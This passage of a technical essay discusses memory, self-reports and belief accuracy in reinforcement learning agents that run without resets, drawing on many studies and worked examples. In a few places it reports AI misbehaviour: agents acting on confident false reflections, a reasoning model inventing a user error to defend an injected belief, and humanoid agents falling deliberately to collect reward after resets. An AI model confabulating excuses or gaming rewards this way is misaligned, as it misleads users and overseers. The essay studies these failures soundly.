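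Wiping an agent's memory would sometimes help. *Honest Lying* (2026) studies language-model agents that write a reflection after each failure and reread it on later attempts. Some agents wrote confident but false accounts of the task and kept acting on them, even though the environment presented the correct task again at every reset. In some environments, the agents could solve the task without this memory and did worse with it. Wiping the memory would have removed the false belief, but also the cause of the failures, which an explanation has to identify.

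### Starting from an older memory

In its general form, Causal Self-Talk can replace $m_t$ with the memory state $m_{t'}$ from any earlier step. The robot could return to its memory from an hour ago, which still includes the sticking door and the crowded corridor, and the message would have to cover only the last hour. Roy and colleagues suggested this as a way for agents to combine inserted messages with what they remember, but they did not test it, and no later study appears to have done so in a reinforcement learning agent.

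They also suggest starting training from old memory states taken from other episodes. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) gives some evidence that this can work. Recurrent language models often fail on text much longer than their training sequences, and the paper attributes this to memory states that training never covered. The researchers trained the models further, starting each sequence from the final memory state of a different sequence. After 100 training steps, about 0.02% of the original training budget, the models could handle longer sequences.

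The closest existing system is the language-model agent in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which can open a branch to work on part of a task. When the agent finishes the branch, its context returns to what it was when the branch began, plus a short message about the outcome. The agent therefore continues from an older memory and a report, much as in the general form of Causal Self-Talk. The world is not reset, so any files the agent edited in the branch stay edited.

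The study compared this agent with two others, one that summarised its work whenever its context filled up and one that kept everything in a context ten times larger. All three used the same language model and the same basic reinforcement learning method.

| What the agent kept | Research questions solved | Software tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| A summary of its work | 52.7% | 55.0% |
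| An older context and a message | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The advantage over summaries is small, at 6 of 150 research questions and 7 of 500 software tasks. With additional rewards for using branches well, the scores rose to 62.0% and 58.0%. These results suggest that agents can learn to work from an older memory and a message. They are not evidence of causal faithfulness, because the comparison measures only task success, not the effect of changing the message.

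When such an agent is trained, its earlier outputs can affect its later training data, a complication that resetting to $m_0$ avoids. *FoldAct* (2025) points out that an agent's summaries determine what it observes later, so its training data change as its summaries change. In Causal Self-Talk, an older memory state would likewise contain traces of earlier messages, whereas $m_0$ contains none.

### When the message and the memory disagree

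An agent that returns to an older memory instead of $m_0$ may have good reason to doubt a message. Suppose someone inserts the message "red" in the earlier example, where a single object was last seen in the blue room one trial ago. The agent's memory supports a probability of 0.925 for the blue room and 0.025 for each of the others.

If messages are right 85% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other three rooms and unrelated to what the agent remembers, Bayes' rule gives these weights:

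$$\text{blue: } 0.925 \times 0.05 \approx 0.046, \qquad \text{red: } 0.025 \times 0.85 \approx 0.021$$

Dividing by the total over all four rooms gives a probability of 0.66 for the blue room and 0.30 for the red one, so the agent should still go to the blue room. If its memory were 20 trials old, memory alone would give the blue room a probability of only 0.34, and after the same message the red room would be the best choice, at 0.83.

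The causal test used in DaxDucks would count the sensible trip to the blue room as a failure. A fairer test for an agent with a memory would measure whether the message changes its behaviour by the right amount, given how reliable messages are and how old the memory is.

However, the agent may not know how old its memory is. Restoring a memory state from 20 trials ago also restores any record of time it contained. Unless the message or the next observation reveals the gap, the agent will treat an old sighting as recent and give the blue room 0.66 when it should give it 0.08. Including the time since $t'$ in the message might solve this.

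Some language-model agents already have to combine a stated belief with a memory. The agents in *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) state a belief about their surroundings, then use both that belief and their interaction history to choose an action. *Belief Memory* (2026) stores several competing conclusions with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities as observations arrive. An inserted message might enter such a memory as further evidence instead of overwriting the stored conclusions.

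An agent can also give an inserted belief too much weight. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers recorded the internal state that a language model forms when it is about to write about a quark, then inserted it while the model was working on a request for a haiku about something else. The model wrote about a quark, even when confronted with the real request, and mostly explained the mismatch by inventing a user error. This behaviour would get a perfect score on a test of whether behaviour follows the inserted belief, but it is undesirable in an agent with good evidence that the belief is false.

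### Choosing what to train on

The reward version of Causal Self-Talk is risky when nobody can reset the environment, because anything the agent breaks after losing its memory stays broken. The reconstruction and distillation versions avoid this problem by working from recordings. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robot policies that write out their reasoning before acting, calls it "generally impractical" to train directly for faithfulness under interventions. The paper instead rewards a weaker condition that can be checked without changing the reasoning.

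A DaxDucks episode contains 12,497,500 possible pairs of an earlier and a later step, but always using $m_0$ as the earlier state left only 4,999. A run of $T$ steps contains $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, so a million steps contain about 500 billion, and the number grows without limit if the run never ends. The training procedure therefore has to select a subset of the pairs.

One option is to allow only memory states from a recent window of, say, the last 1,000 steps. This leaves about a billion pairs in a million-step run, but it limits what the agent learns to use messages for. If the robot found the parcel 10,000 steps ago and still remembers where, every memory state in the window also contains the parcel's location. No training example would then reward the robot for using a message about the parcel.

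Picking pairs at random from the whole recording has the opposite problem, because the old memories would nearly always be badly out of date. In a million-step run, only about 0.2% of the pairs are less than 1,000 steps apart. The agent would learn to rely on messages regardless of its memory, much as it does after a reset to $m_0$. It might be better to pick gaps evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that gaps of 10 to 100 steps are as common as gaps of 10,000 to 100,000.

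Distillation also needs a rule for how long to compare the original policy with the one that follows from the old memory. Roy and colleagues' blocks ended with probability 0.03 at each step, so a comparison that began with a block reached $\Delta t$ steps ahead with a probability of roughly $0.97^{\Delta t}$. On average, this works like a discount factor of 0.97, so it doesn't require an episode to end. But a difference in behaviour 100 steps later has a weight of only about 0.05, and one 1,000 steps later has practically none. If the robot needs a piece of information once a day, leaving it out of the message would hardly change the loss.

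A discount factor of 0.999 would give a difference 1,000 steps later a weight of 0.37. But longer comparisons also have a problem, because the recorded observations depend on the original agent's actions. If that agent walked into the blue room and found the duck, the version with the old memory sees the duck in the recording too. It no longer needs the message after that, so the rest of the comparison is a poor test of whether the message was good.

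### Labels that wait for an ending

The Sokoban probes depend on episodes because the label "never" meant that the agent would not push a box off a square again "for the remainder of the episode". In a continuing task, nobody could assign this label with certainty. It would also usually be wrong, because a robot that moves boxes around a warehouse for years will eventually use almost every part of the floor.

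The simplest replacement is a finite horizon, such as "not within the next 50 steps". Researchers could then label each square after 50 steps. This would suit the Sokoban network fairly well, since Taufeeque and colleagues found that its long-term plan channels cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. However, the label would change when a planned push went from 51 steps away to 50, even if the plan stayed the same.

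A discounted label avoids the abrupt change. If $K$ is the number of steps until the next push off a square in a given direction, the probe could predict

$$d = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^K\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, a push that is certain to happen in 10 steps gives 0.82, one in 50 steps gives 0.36, and one in 200 steps gives 0.02. A push that never comes gives 0. Training would not have to wait for the outcome, because each estimate can move towards a target computed one step later, as in Q-learning. The target is $\gamma$ if the push happens at that step, and $\gamma$ times the new estimate otherwise.

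Interventions are harder to replace than labels. Bush and colleagues could run the same level with and without a change to the agent's plan, but an environment without resets allows only one attempt. Researchers can still copy the agent's network and memory, edit the copy and compare its next action with the original's. To find out whether the edited copy would complete a different route, they would need to run it in a simulator or let it act in the real environment.

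### How ordinary agents learn without resets

Even without a self-model, agents often learn much less well when nobody resets their environment. Wan and colleagues tested this with five simulated robots and four standard learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). The agents produced no reports. The tasks involved little or no hidden information, so the results concern the lack of resets rather than memory.

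All resets were removed from the tasks, and some tasks were adjusted so that the robots could keep going. A robot arm got a new target every 50 steps while its joints stayed where they were, and a four-legged robot got a wider range of leg movement so that it could recover after flipping over. Each algorithm ran ten times on each task, for 3 million steps per run. For comparison, each task also had three versions with random resets, at probabilities of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per step.

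The table shows how much more reward the agents earned with random resets than without them. The percentages use the reward of a policy that acts at random as the baseline.

| Task | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer: swim forward | 370% | 465% | 1,384% | 9% |
| HumanoidStandup: stand up | 35% | 47% | 201% | 13% |
| Reacher: reach a target | – | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Pusher: push an object to a target | 2% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
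| SpecialAnt: walk forward on four legs | 37% | 46% | 150% | 34% |

The missing value is for a case where the agent did worse than random without resets. Each figure uses the best of the three reset probabilities, which slightly favours resets, and not all of the differences are statistically significant. But the gains in Swimmer, and SAC's gains in HumanoidStandup and SpecialAnt, are too large to dismiss.

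One reason the researchers found for the difference was too little exploration. In HumanoidStandup, a DDPG agent stayed in nearly the same low-reward position for long periods because it had not discovered how to get out, though it was able to. A random reset moved it out of that position.

In Swimmer, the simulator records the angle of the robot's front segment without wrapping it after a full turn. Over the first million steps of one TD3 run, this angle drifted from 0 to about −50 radians, or roughly eight full turns. The agent therefore kept receiving angle values it had never seen, even though the robot had been in the same physical position before. Random resets kept the angle close to its starting value.

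To check this explanation, Wan and colleagues wrapped the observed angles into a single turn without changing the physics. Reward rose by 1,608% for DDPG, 347% for TD3 and 1,027% for SAC compared with the original task.

Resets can also become part of an agent's strategy. In the tasks with a penalty for each fall and reset, agents trained on the continuing version usually fell more often and earned more reward than agents trained on an episodic version. With SAC, a simulated humanoid trained on the continuing version triggered about 164 resets in 10,000 steps and earned a reward of 8.0 per step, while one trained on the episodic version triggered about one reset and earned 6.2 per step. An explanation of why the first humanoid fell would have to mention the reward it could expect after the reset, which a self-model that stopped at the end of an episode would leave out.

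Making agents plan further ahead has a cost as well. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 usually lowered reward, by between 42% and 75% for the humanoid that resets when it is about to fall. Under conditions that usually hold in continuing tasks, the value of a state is the sum of two parts:

$$v(s) = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma} + h(s)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward per step and $h(s)$ is how much better or worse the state is than average. Only $h(s)$ helps the agent choose. With an average reward of 5, the other part is 500 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 5,000 when $\gamma = 0.999$, so a small percentage error in the network's estimate can hide the differences between states.

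Reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from every reward, removes much of this shared part. Across 15 robot tasks, it raised average reward by 9% to 158%, depending on the algorithm. The 158% was for SAC, and almost all of it came from one task, Swimmer. Larger discount factors still hurt performance with reward centering, but less severely. An agent that must use information from long ago, or report plans far into the future, would face the same trade-off.

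### Reports about unfamiliar states

The Swimmer result from Wan and colleagues suggests how a decoder could fail in a long run. This is an inference, since they trained no decoders and no one has measured such a failure.

Suppose a linear decoder estimates the angle of the robot's front segment and was trained on runs with frequent resets, where the angle stays within one turn. The decoder overestimates every angle by 2%. At 1 radian, the error is about one degree, which is too small to notice. At −50 radians, it is a full radian, or 57 degrees, even though the segment is in an ordinary position, pointing about 15 degrees away from its starting direction.

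Wrapping the label would help with angles, but many quantities have no natural limit, such as the distance travelled or the number of completed trials. These would need labels with a fixed range, such as the time since the agent last saw an object, with anything over a day labelled "more than a day". The set of possible labels can also become outdated. If the building gets a new room, a decoder that can only output the old rooms will assign the parcel to one of them even when it is in the new room.

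Memory states may leave the range covered in training even if the labels stay within it. The work on recurrent language models found that this could happen just because the input was longer. A decoder would then receive states unlike those it was trained on, even in a familiar situation. When training sequences started from the final states of other sequences, the distribution of memory states changed little over time. This might also help decoders, but the study did not test any.

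### Agents that keep learning

So far, the agent's network has stayed the same while its memory changed. If the agent also keeps learning, its self-model may accurately describe a policy it no longer has.

Learning changes the function $f$ that updates the memory, which also changes what the numbers in a memory state mean. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski et al.) describes this problem in training on stored experience. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) explains the two usual options. Researchers can store memory states along with the experience, but these become less accurate with every update, or they can rebuild the memory by running the current network over several earlier observations, which takes extra computation. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*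 (2022) describes an algorithm that can recompute its stored memory states before each pass over the data.

The general form of Causal Self-Talk would need memory states that might be months old. A stored state would still contain the information the agent had then, but the current network might decode it incorrectly. Rebuilding the memory from the last few hundred observations would produce a state the network can decode, but without anything the agent learned earlier. Recomputing the memory from the agent's whole history would solve both problems, but the computation required would grow for as long as the agent runs.

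Labels can also become outdated when the agent's policy changes. Unlike the true location of a duck, a label such as "I would have gone to the red room without this message" depends on that policy. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when language models learn to explain themselves from old labels of this kind.

In one of their tasks, a model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint such as "Hint: A". It then had to predict whether and how its answer would change without the hint. The researchers obtained the correct explanations by running the original model with and without the hint. They then trained the model on this fixed set of explanations, with a penalty for changing its answers:

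$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\text{original answers} \,\Vert\, \text{current answers})$$

The model's behaviour still changed somewhat, so some of the explanations it was learning from became inaccurate. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time, an effect the researchers call introspective coupling. The rate was 82% in a task where the model judged people's conduct in personal stories, and 63% in a task about refusing requests.

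The effect depended on the penalty. Without it, the model's behaviour changed much more, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. In another experiment, the researchers made new labels at every training step and controlled how many of them matched the model's current behaviour. The explanations followed current behaviour when at least 70% of the labels matched, but became poor at 60% or less. However, an experiment with different learning rates produced evidence that this level of agreement doesn't fully explain the results.

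Guo and colleagues suspected that the model explains its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it. To check, they copied internal activations from one question to another and measured the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

The model could also explain behaviour it learned later. While it was learning to explain its answers to ordinary questions, the researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions about invented things. It explained 90.5% of these answers correctly, although it had never seen an explanation for any of them. When the researchers mixed in ordinary training data that changed how the model responded to hints or requests, its explanations changed to match.

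This is encouraging for agents that keep learning, because somewhat outdated labels can still produce up-to-date explanations. But labels become more outdated over time. If 1% of the labels that still matched became wrong each day and stayed wrong, agreement would fall below 70% after 36 days. The penalty also keeps the model close to its old behaviour, which partly defeats the purpose of continued learning. In the hint task, however, a weight of about 0.005 was enough, compared with the usual 1.

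The experiments used language models that answered separate questions, not agents that build up a memory over months. The method also needs behaviour that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request whatever the user's role, it can explain itself correctly by always giving the same answer, without learning anything about itself.

### Robots that refit a model of their own body

Roboticists use the term "self-model" differently, to mean a model that predicts how a robot's own body will move. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained such models on the random movements of six simulated robots. Each model predicts a robot's next state from its current state and a motor command. Researchers can then train a policy in the model instead of on the robot.

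The researchers compared this with reinforcement learning from the same amount of data. With 1,000 recorded states, the advantage of the self-model grew with the number of ways the robot could move ($R^2 = 0.90$), although the line was fitted to only six robots. On a real robot with 12 motors, the policy trained with a self-model did 3,000% better. The same kind of model also let a simulated robot learn to jump without collecting any new movement data. But the researchers reset the real robot every 100 steps, so that experiment isn't evidence about operating without resets.

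Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which self-models helped robots recover from damage such as the loss of a leg, but they did not test this. In principle, a damaged robot would detect that its movements no longer match the model's predictions. It could then refit the model to its recent movements and use the result to learn a new way of walking. The choice of data would matter, because if the robot refitted the model to its last 1,000 movements, then 300 movements after losing the leg, 70% of the data would still come from before the damage.

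A body model is relatively easy to keep up to date because the robot's sensors show whether the last prediction was right at every step. An agent's reports about its plans could have the same advantage. If a robot reports that it is heading for the blue room, the next few minutes will show whether it was. But if it reports that the parcel is in the blue room and never goes to look, nothing in its own experience will correct the report. In a robot that runs for months, reports about plans could therefore stay accurate long after some reports about beliefs had become wrong.

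## Keeping an agent's beliefs accurate over long horizons

In the four-room example, the object moves to a random room with probability 0.1 after each trial, so an agent that last saw it in the blue room should give that room a probability of 0.925 one trial later. Each further trial without a look moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 1/4, the value for an agent with no information. After $k$ such trials, the correct belief in the blue room is

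$$b_k = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \times 0.9^k$$

### A wrong model of how the world changes

Suppose the agent learned its task in a building where objects moved with a probability of only 0.01. In the new building it still uses the old probability, so it calculates with 0.99 instead of 0.9.

| Trials without a look | Correct belief in the blue room | Agent's belief in the blue room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
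| 5 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The error peaks at about 0.53 after 25 trials, then shrinks because both beliefs approach 1/4.

If the agent reports 0.86 after 20 trials and acts on it, the report can pass both tests of faithfulness even though the belief is false, because those tests compare reports with the agent's behaviour. Only a comparison with the world would reveal the error. Retraining the decoder alone on labels from the new building could produce the opposite mismatch. If the memory records how long ago the sighting was, the decoder would learn to report the correct probability, 0.34, but the policy would still act as if it were 0.86, so the report would no longer match the belief guiding the agent's behaviour.

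The blue room remains the best single guess however long the agent waits, so the wrong rate does no harm if the agent only has to pick a room. It does harm when the agent has to decide whether to get more information. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 if it enters the right room first and 0 otherwise, and taking a hint that reveals the location reduces the reward by 0.2. After 20 trials, an agent with the correct belief would take the hint and get 0.8. The agent with the wrong rate would expect 0.86 without the hint, decline it, and get 0.34 on average.

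A wrong rate can also delay the observation that would correct it. An agent that checks on the object once its belief falls below one half would wait 110 trials at the wrong rate instead of 11 at the correct one.

Checking more often would let the agent learn the true rate. If it looked after every trial, it would find the object missing from its last location 7.5% of the time, while expecting 0.75%. Over 40 looks, it would be surprised about three times instead of the expected 0.3. A network with fixed weights could use this evidence if training in buildings with different rates had taught it to track surprises in memory. Without such training, someone would have to change the weights.

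### When errors fade

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) splits the error in a belief update into three parts: a wrong model of the observations, a wrong model of how the world changes, and earlier error that survives the update. The four-room agent makes no observations, so only the last two apply. The first trial adds an error of 0.0675, and the second update keeps 99% of that and adds another 0.061. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) similarly separates the loss caused by a wrong model from the loss caused by a wrong starting belief. The error in the starting belief is introduced only once and may fade, but a wrong model keeps adding new errors.

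Filter stability means that the effect of a wrong starting belief fades as the agent keeps updating. Changes in the world can cause this even without new observations. Suppose one agent starts certain that an object is in the blue room, another starts certain that it is in the red room, and both use the correct rate of movement. If neither looks, their probabilities for the blue room differ by $0.9^k$ after $k$ trials, or about 0.12 after 20. If the object never moved, the difference would last until one of them looked.

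Informative observations can also make errors fade. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, assume that any two different beliefs $b$ and $b'$ predict noticeably different observations:

$$\lVert O^\top b - O^\top b' \rVert_1 \;\ge\; \kappa\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

Here $O^\top b$ is the distribution over observations that $b$ predicts, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ sums the absolute differences. Every observation identifies the state when $\kappa = 1$, while at $\kappa = 0$ some pair of different beliefs predicts the same distribution over observations. A sensor that shows the true room half the time and a random room otherwise has $\kappa = 1/2$.

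They then compare an agent that starts with the correct belief and one that starts with equal probabilities for all $S$ states. If both update with the correct model, the expected difference between their beliefs after $t$ steps is at most

$$S\,(1-\kappa^4)^t$$

For four states, this bound falls below 0.1 after 4 steps if $\kappa = 0.9$, 58 steps if $\kappa = 0.5$, and about 37,000 steps if $\kappa = 0.1$. The actual error may fade much faster. The theorem requires no assumption about how the world changes, so it applies more widely than earlier results that required the world to keep mixing its states whatever the agent did.

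DaxDucks doesn't satisfy the assumption. From the central room, the agent sees the same thing wherever the dax is, so $\kappa = 0$. Errors in DaxDucks fade because the environment shuffles the names or because the agent goes and reads a name. When an agent can choose where to look, $\kappa$ will often be 0, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

The bound also applies only to the average disagreement, so a single observation can still make a small disagreement much larger. For example, two agents might both be 99% sure the object is in the green room, with one putting the remaining 1% on the blue room and the other on the red room. If they find the green room empty, one becomes certain of blue and the other of red. This happens about once in a hundred cases, so the average disagreement doesn't grow. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) uses a stricter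 definition of filter stability, in which any two beliefs must move closer at every step. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) states that such worst-case stability is generally unavailable when an agent's actions influence the system, and instead bounds the error for a fixed policy.

Golowich and colleagues assume a correct model. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2007), in *The Value of Observation for Monitoring Dynamic Systems*, had already studied what happens when the model is slightly wrong. In their method, the agent mixes a little of the uniform distribution into its belief at every step so that it never becomes too confident to revise it.

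The sensor with $\kappa = 1/2$ shows why this helps. It displays the true room with probability 0.625 and each other room with probability 0.125, so every "blue" reading multiplies the odds of blue against red by 5. If an agent believes objects never move and has received 20 more "blue" readings than "red" ones, its odds are $5^{20}$ to 1 in favour of blue. If the object then moves to the red room, the agent needs 20 more "red" readings than "blue" ones to return to even odds. Mixing in 1% of the uniform distribution keeps the red room's probability at 0.0025 or more, so four "red" readings in a row make red the most probable room.

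Let $Z_t$ be the expected difference between the correct belief and the agent's belief, measured by $D_{KL}$. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that

$$Z_{t+1} \le Z_t + \varepsilon - \alpha Z_t^2$$

The term $\varepsilon$ covers the error that the wrong model and the mixing add at each step. The last term is the correction from observations, which grows with the error. If the starting belief is close enough to the correct one, $Z_t$ never exceeds $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\alpha}$, where the two terms balance. This limit is inversely proportional to $\kappa$, so making the observations half as informative doubles it. An agent with a slightly wrong model can therefore keep roughly accurate beliefs indefinitely, as long as its observations remain informative.

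### When planning is intractable

Even when a belief is easy to update, the best action can be much harder to choose because it can depend on the whole history. With 4 actions and 5 possible observations, each step can go 20 ways, so there are about 10 trillion possible histories after ten steps.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that finding the best policy for a partially observed problem with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and most researchers believe they take more than polynomial time. The paper also showed that an agent with a small memory and fast updates, such as a recurrent network, probably can't follow the best policy in every such problem, even after unlimited computation in advance.

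Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy achieves a given value. This holds for discounted, undiscounted and average reward. Their result on approximate answers covers only undiscounted objectives. With discounting, an approximate planner can ignore the distant future. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and no reward exceeds 1, everything after the first 200 steps adds at most 0.0007 to the return, although searching those 200 steps may still take far too long.

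Practical agents may still succeed, because these results concern the hardest cases and an agent needs only a good policy for its own environment. Golowich and colleagues point out that one of the hardness proofs by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis uses problems in which the agent observes nothing. When $\kappa$ is above some fixed value, their planner finds a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It uses only a window of recent actions and observations, since the effect of older ones has mostly faded. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no polynomial-time method can solve all problems of this kind.

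Planning can be manageable even when old errors fade slowly. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only that a single observation be enough to guess the current state with at least a fixed probability of being right, whatever that state is. If each observation is compatible with at most four states, a random guess among them is right at least a quarter of the time. Over 17 steps, at least one such guess is right with more than 99% probability.

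A correct guess would make everything before it irrelevant. The planner can't identify which guesses were correct, so it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last correct one. Dobson and colleagues also construct a problem where their method works even though the number of steps a wrong starting belief takes to fade is proportional to the number of states. Their condition is easier to check too, because computing the best guessing probability takes polynomial time, while finding the best $\kappa$ is NP-hard.

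These planning methods need a correct model of the environment, which an agent trained by reinforcement learning usually lacks. They show that accurate beliefs and good decisions can be computationally feasible, but not that training will produce them.

### Missed observations

When a robot's camera fails for an hour, or the robot is in another part of the building, the correct update uses only the prediction step, as in the trials without a look. A missing signal may also be evidence. For example, a parcel whose radio tag stops responding may have left the building.

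A trained network can be bad at predicting without observations if it rarely had to do so in training. Islam and Huber (2026) studied this problem in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, using a model that makes two estimates of its environment's hidden state. One uses the previous estimate, the last action and the new image, and the other uses only the previous estimate and the last action. When images show nearly everything, the model can rely on them and learn little about how the environment changes.

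Islam and Huber therefore hid random parts of each training image. At every step, they randomly chose what share of the pixels to leave visible, from almost none to almost all, and they scored the model's reconstructions only on those pixels. In testing, the model saw complete images, but it chose actions by predicting several steps ahead without seeing any images of those steps. Performance improved in three of four simulated control tasks. It hardly changed in the fourth, probably because a swinging pole sometimes left the camera's view, so ordinary training already included some missing information.

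The model learned from images and rewards, without labels for the hidden state. The study measured performance over short planning horizons rather than the accuracy of the model's beliefs, so it is only indirect evidence that this training would keep a robot's beliefs correct for an hour without a camera.

### Memories that outlast their training

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network by calculating how a change at one step would have affected errors at later steps. The storage it needs grows with the length of the run, so the truncated version splits the run into chunks. The memory state passes from each chunk to the next, but the learning signal doesn't pass back across the boundary. If each chunk lasts 100 steps and the agent needs at step 500 something it saw at step 30, the error at step 500 can't directly train it to store that information.

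Longer chunks don't fully solve the problem, because learning through thousands of memory updates is difficult. *Memo* (2025) tested this in a T-Maze whose corridor can be 10,000 steps long. An agent that kept a single summary and repeatedly rewrote it took ten times as long to first reach a perfect average reward as one that accumulated its summaries. The first agent also never kept that score for three checkpoints in a row.

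Other designs can retain information for far longer than the sequences they were trained on. *ELMUR* (2025) gives a transformer an external memory that it can update. After training with a context of 10 steps, the agent remembered the T-Maze's cue through corridors of up to a million steps.

But the cue in a T-Maze never becomes outdated. An agent that remembered "blue" perfectly for 20 trials of the four-room example would have the same false belief as one that thinks objects never move. The agent also has to remember when it saw the object and become less confident as time passes. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a related ability, replacing old information with new. In its Endless T-Maze, agents go through a series of corridors and have to keep updating what they remember, in some tests more often than they did in training.

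Long runs test memory only if the task requires memory. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) runs a trained agent in one task for 4,000 steps and counts its successes in each 500-step window. It also wipes the agent's memory between attempts to isolate the effect of what carries over. At the training length, agents with memory always succeeded in a T-Maze, while a version without memory succeeded about half the time. In MazeRunner, the advantage of memory was small and inconsistent.

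The most detailed evidence on why recurrent memories fail in long runs comes from language models. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* measured how much a model's predictions changed when the earliest part of a text was removed. In models that failed on long texts, these early tokens had far too much influence and interfered with the use of recent ones. In one model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the memory state also nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. More training can make this worse, as a small model began to fail on long texts only after very long training on short ones.

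Truncated backpropagation worked about as well as starting each sequence from the final memory state of an unrelated sequence. Starting from random noise did little for the larger models, so the starting states apparently need to resemble those that occur in real long runs. With 500 steps of further training, models trained on sequences of about 2,000 tokens could handle 128,000, but their recall was not always good. On a copying task three times longer than in training, character accuracy rose from 27% to only 47%.

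These results may not carry over to agents, because an agent's observations depend on what it does, while the kind of text a model reads stays much the same from start to finish. If a faulty memory sends a robot to an unfamiliar part of the building, the new observations may move the memory even further outside the range it had in training.

### Carrying an estimate and its uncertainty

An agent can remember its best guess without remembering how confident it should be in that guess. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) proposes keeping both in the fixed-size memory of RWKV, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The policy receives an estimate $\mu_t$ and a measure of its uncertainty $\Sigma_t$, both computed from that memory.

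In the pilot experiment, each episode has a hidden value of −1 or +1. At each of up to ten steps, the agent receives the value plus random noise and can guess the value or wait. The reward is 1 for a correct guess, −1 for a wrong one and −0.05 for waiting. The noise level is also hidden and varies between episodes, so the agent has to judge how far to trust its readings. Xiao compared three agents, each trained three times. The last column shows returns when the noise was greater than any in training.

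| Agent | All training noise levels | Noisiest training episodes | Noisier than training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.809 ± 0.018 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Ordinary recurrent memory | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.820 ± 0.021 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.822 ± 0.030 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The gains from explicit uncertainty are smaller than the error ranges, so they could easily be due to chance. Even the agent without memory did nearly as well as the others, which makes this a weak test of memory.

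Xiao also measured calibration error, the typical gap between an agent's confidence in its guesses and how often they are right. It rose from 0.025 under training conditions to 0.160 under the stronger noise for the agent with explicit uncertainty, and from 0.024 to 0.164 for the ordinary recurrent agent. Representing uncertainty explicitly therefore did little to correct a wrong assumption about the noise.

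Training the memory to match the correct belief, calculated with information from the simulator, made the results slightly worse. The return under stronger noise fell to 0.634 and the calibration error rose to 0.170. Xiao attributes this to the agent becoming too specialised to its training conditions. Labels that are correct in the simulator can thus teach an agent to update its beliefs in a way that is wrong elsewhere. The result comes from only three runs, so it is suggestive at best, and ten-step episodes can't show how any of these memories would behave over months.

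Xiao also gives a bound on how much an inaccurate belief can cost. If the belief in memory is always within $\varepsilon$ of the correct one in total variation distance and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best policy that uses the whole history. The largest loss possible is $2/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1-\gamma$. That means an error below 0.05 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and below 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.999$. An agent that plans far ahead needs much more accurate beliefs before this bound guarantees anything.

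### Things the agent cannot name

Suppose someone takes the object out of the building, but the agent's list of states contains only the four rooms. Each time the agent finds a room empty, it divides that room's probability among the others. After three empty rooms, it is certain that the object is in the fourth. When it finds that room empty too, every probability is zero. The belief update divides by their total, $Z$, which is also zero, so the result is undefined.

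Adding a fifth state, "somewhere else", solves part of the problem. If its probability starts at 0.02 and the four rooms share the rest equally, it rises to 0.075 after three empty rooms and to 1 after four. The agent then knows that its list is incomplete, but not where the object is. A more general warning sign is that $Z$ is repeatedly lower than the model predicts, which means the agent keeps observing things it considered unlikely.

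A neural network doesn't keep an explicit list of states, so its policy might act on a true belief about a new room while a decoder with no label for that room outputs the wrong label. Agents that write their beliefs as text can at least name something new. For other agents, someone has to notice the missing category and collect examples of it.

### Grounding beliefs without simulator labels

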